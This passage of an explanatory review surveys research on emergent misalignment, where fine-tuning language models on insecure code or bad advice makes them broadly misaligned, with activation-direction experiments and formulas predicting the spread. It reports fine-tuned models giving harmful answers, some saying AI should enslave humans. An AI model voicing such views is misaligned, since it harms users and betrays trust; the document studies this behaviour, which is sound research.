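The scores also depend on the number of fine-tuning examples. With 10 examples instead of 100, the pretrained transformer's R-IB on Othello was 0.86 and its D-IB was 0.36. With 500 examples, they were 0.58 and 0.85. The probe therefore measures the combined bias of a pretrained model and a fine-tuning procedure.

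Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. Many different boards allow the same moves, and a network can predict legal moves without distinguishing these boards. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. All five networks showed such a gap in both tasks. When they fine-tuned a network to predict the whole board, it often got some tiles wrong, but the board it predicted still allowed the right set of legal moves.

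The board predictions are better evidence for this explanation than the gap in D-IB, because a network that simply treated nearby positions alike could produce the same kind of gap. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves, but they are also close together. They are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for pairs that allow different moves.

Pretraining can help a network even if it scores low on the probe. When Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer to tell which colour had more tiles on the board, its accuracy was 75.4% without pretraining and 95.6% with it. Networks with better probe scores tended to do better on this task and two similar ones.

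### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models can generalise from fine-tuning data in ways that few people expect. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were harmful or malicious, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

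The training data resemble an ambiguous training set because they fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave badly". Context can change which rule the model learns. When the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a lesson on security, training on the same code didn't have a similar effect. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model's behaviour depends on both the code and the intent that the examples imply.

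The effect also appeared in a base model, which has had pretraining but no further training to make it helpful and safe, so pretraining can be enough to create the bias. The exact rate is uncertain because the researchers had to put the questions inside a coding task, and some answers could count as either insecure code or broader misbehaviour.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed before the discovery of emergent misalignment was published had found it highly unexpected. They reproduced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, using new datasets such as bad medical advice. They needed to train only a rank-1 adapter, the simplest kind of added matrix, and left the original weights unchanged.

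Emergent misalignment was less common in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which reports it consistently in only two of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping the training early avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Betley and colleagues had concluded from their own training curves that early stopping was not a simple solution. The disagreement may come from which models were tested and how much misbehaviour counts as consistent.

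*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. "Broadly misaligned" is therefore an informal description, much like "texture-biased".

Benign training data can also lead to broad generalisation. In December 2025, Betley and co-authors described "weird generalisation", in which training a model on a narrow behaviour leads to a broader one. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) found that training a model to take a narrow political stance can give it a broader ideology.

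### Whether the general solution is easier

Soligo, Turner and co-authors proposed an explanation for emergent misalignment in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). They used measures of efficiency and stability to show that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026).

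The earlier regression example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model describes each prompt with two numbers, one for how medical it is and one for how much it asks for advice. A medical question is (1, 2) and a cooking question is (0, 2). The model's tendency to give bad advice is a weighted sum of these numbers, and both weights start at zero. If fine-tuning requires a score of 5 on the medical question, gradient descent ends at the weights (1, 2), which also give the cooking question a score of 4. The weights (5, 0) would fit the training data equally well and leave the cooking score at zero, but they require a change more than twice as large. To make gradient descent end at (5, 0) instead, we would have to add a cooking question with a score of 0 to the training data.

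A similar difference in size appears in a study of grokking, where a network first memorises its training data and generalises only much later. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) finds that the generalising solution has a smaller norm than the memorising one because it uses features that the examples share. This result makes the explanation more plausible, but it isn't evidence about language models.

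Zhang and colleagues looked for a less misaligned solution by training a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave a clearly better-behaved model at the same or lower training loss. We would expect this if the general solution is easier to reach. But they varied only the schedule and tested one model on one dataset, so other changes might lead to a narrow solution.

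Even if the general solution is smaller and more stable, gradient descent may reach it for other reasons. Gradient descent on a single ReLU neuron doesn't always end at the solution with the smallest norm, and a language model is far more complicated. One rough test is to vary weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. If a preference for small weights made bad behaviour spread, stronger weight decay might make it spread further. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that changing the weight decay made little difference to how bad behaviour in one domain related to bad behaviour in another. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the amounts they tried may have been too small to matter.

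*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether the general solution might also be easy because the model's loss is nearly flat in that direction, which would let training move along it freely. In the one 14-billion-parameter model tested, the loss instead curved about seven times as sharply in the directions associated with misalignment as in random ones.

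### Reckless speakers and distant prompts

Nadaf proposes that fine-tuning uses a representation of character that the model already has. To find it, Nadaf gave the original model the same text twice, adding a description of the speaker as reckless the first time and cautious the second, and compared the model's activations. The differences pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects, including code.

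Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the directions matter in this model. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how to get the narrow solution without the general one.

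Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning prompts in the original model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to prompts that had been closer to the training data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told the original models to be evil, without fine-tuning, harmfulness had no consistent relationship with distance. They therefore reject the idea that the fine-tuned model simply takes on an evil character.

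They also found that a direction associated with misalignment in one model could have the opposite effect in another. Removing such a direction from a model trained on bad medical advice reduced its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing one taken from a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. This is hard to explain if every dataset brings out the same evil character. The result doesn't directly contradict Nadaf's experiment, because Nadaf looked for directions in the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning.

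The format of the training data matters as well as its subject. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code without changing its meaning, and found that training on the code version led to much less misalignment on ordinary questions. Format also matters in testing. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to write their answers as Python code.

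### Predicting the spread before fine-tuning

The distance that Li and colleagues used can be measured before fine-tuning, so it could have been used to predict which prompts would be affected most. The regression example allows the same kind of prediction, since the change in a prompt's score depends on how much the prompt has in common with the training example. But the published correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the effect on a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged results over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of each network with the strongest correlation. In three of the four datasets, prompts close to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which might itself make harmful answers more likely.

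Mukherjee and colleagues found a way to predict how often a behaviour will appear in a new domain from how often it appears in the training domain. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user, with many different training settings. For each pair of domains, the two rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(new rate) = α + βΦ⁻¹(training rate)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For example, if α is −1 and β is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time will give unsafe advice in the new domain about 16% of the time. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the rate in the new domain rises to about 31%.

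The same line fitted all five models fairly well, although the predictions were less accurate for models left out of the fit, especially for unsafe advice. For unsafe medical and do-it-yourself advice, the slope β was 0.37 when the researchers fine-tuned only the last three layers and 0.63 when they fine-tuned only the first three. The choice of layers made little difference to flattery, which spread almost completely in both cases. The formula is formal in that it gives a number for a new model, but it predicts only a rate, and someone first has to fine-tune other models to find α and β.

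A prediction that holds for one model may fail for another version of the same model. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that an earlier round of fine-tuning can make the effects of a later round spread more widely, even if the two rounds teach different behaviours. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took checkpoints from different points in a language model's pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly across successive checkpoints.
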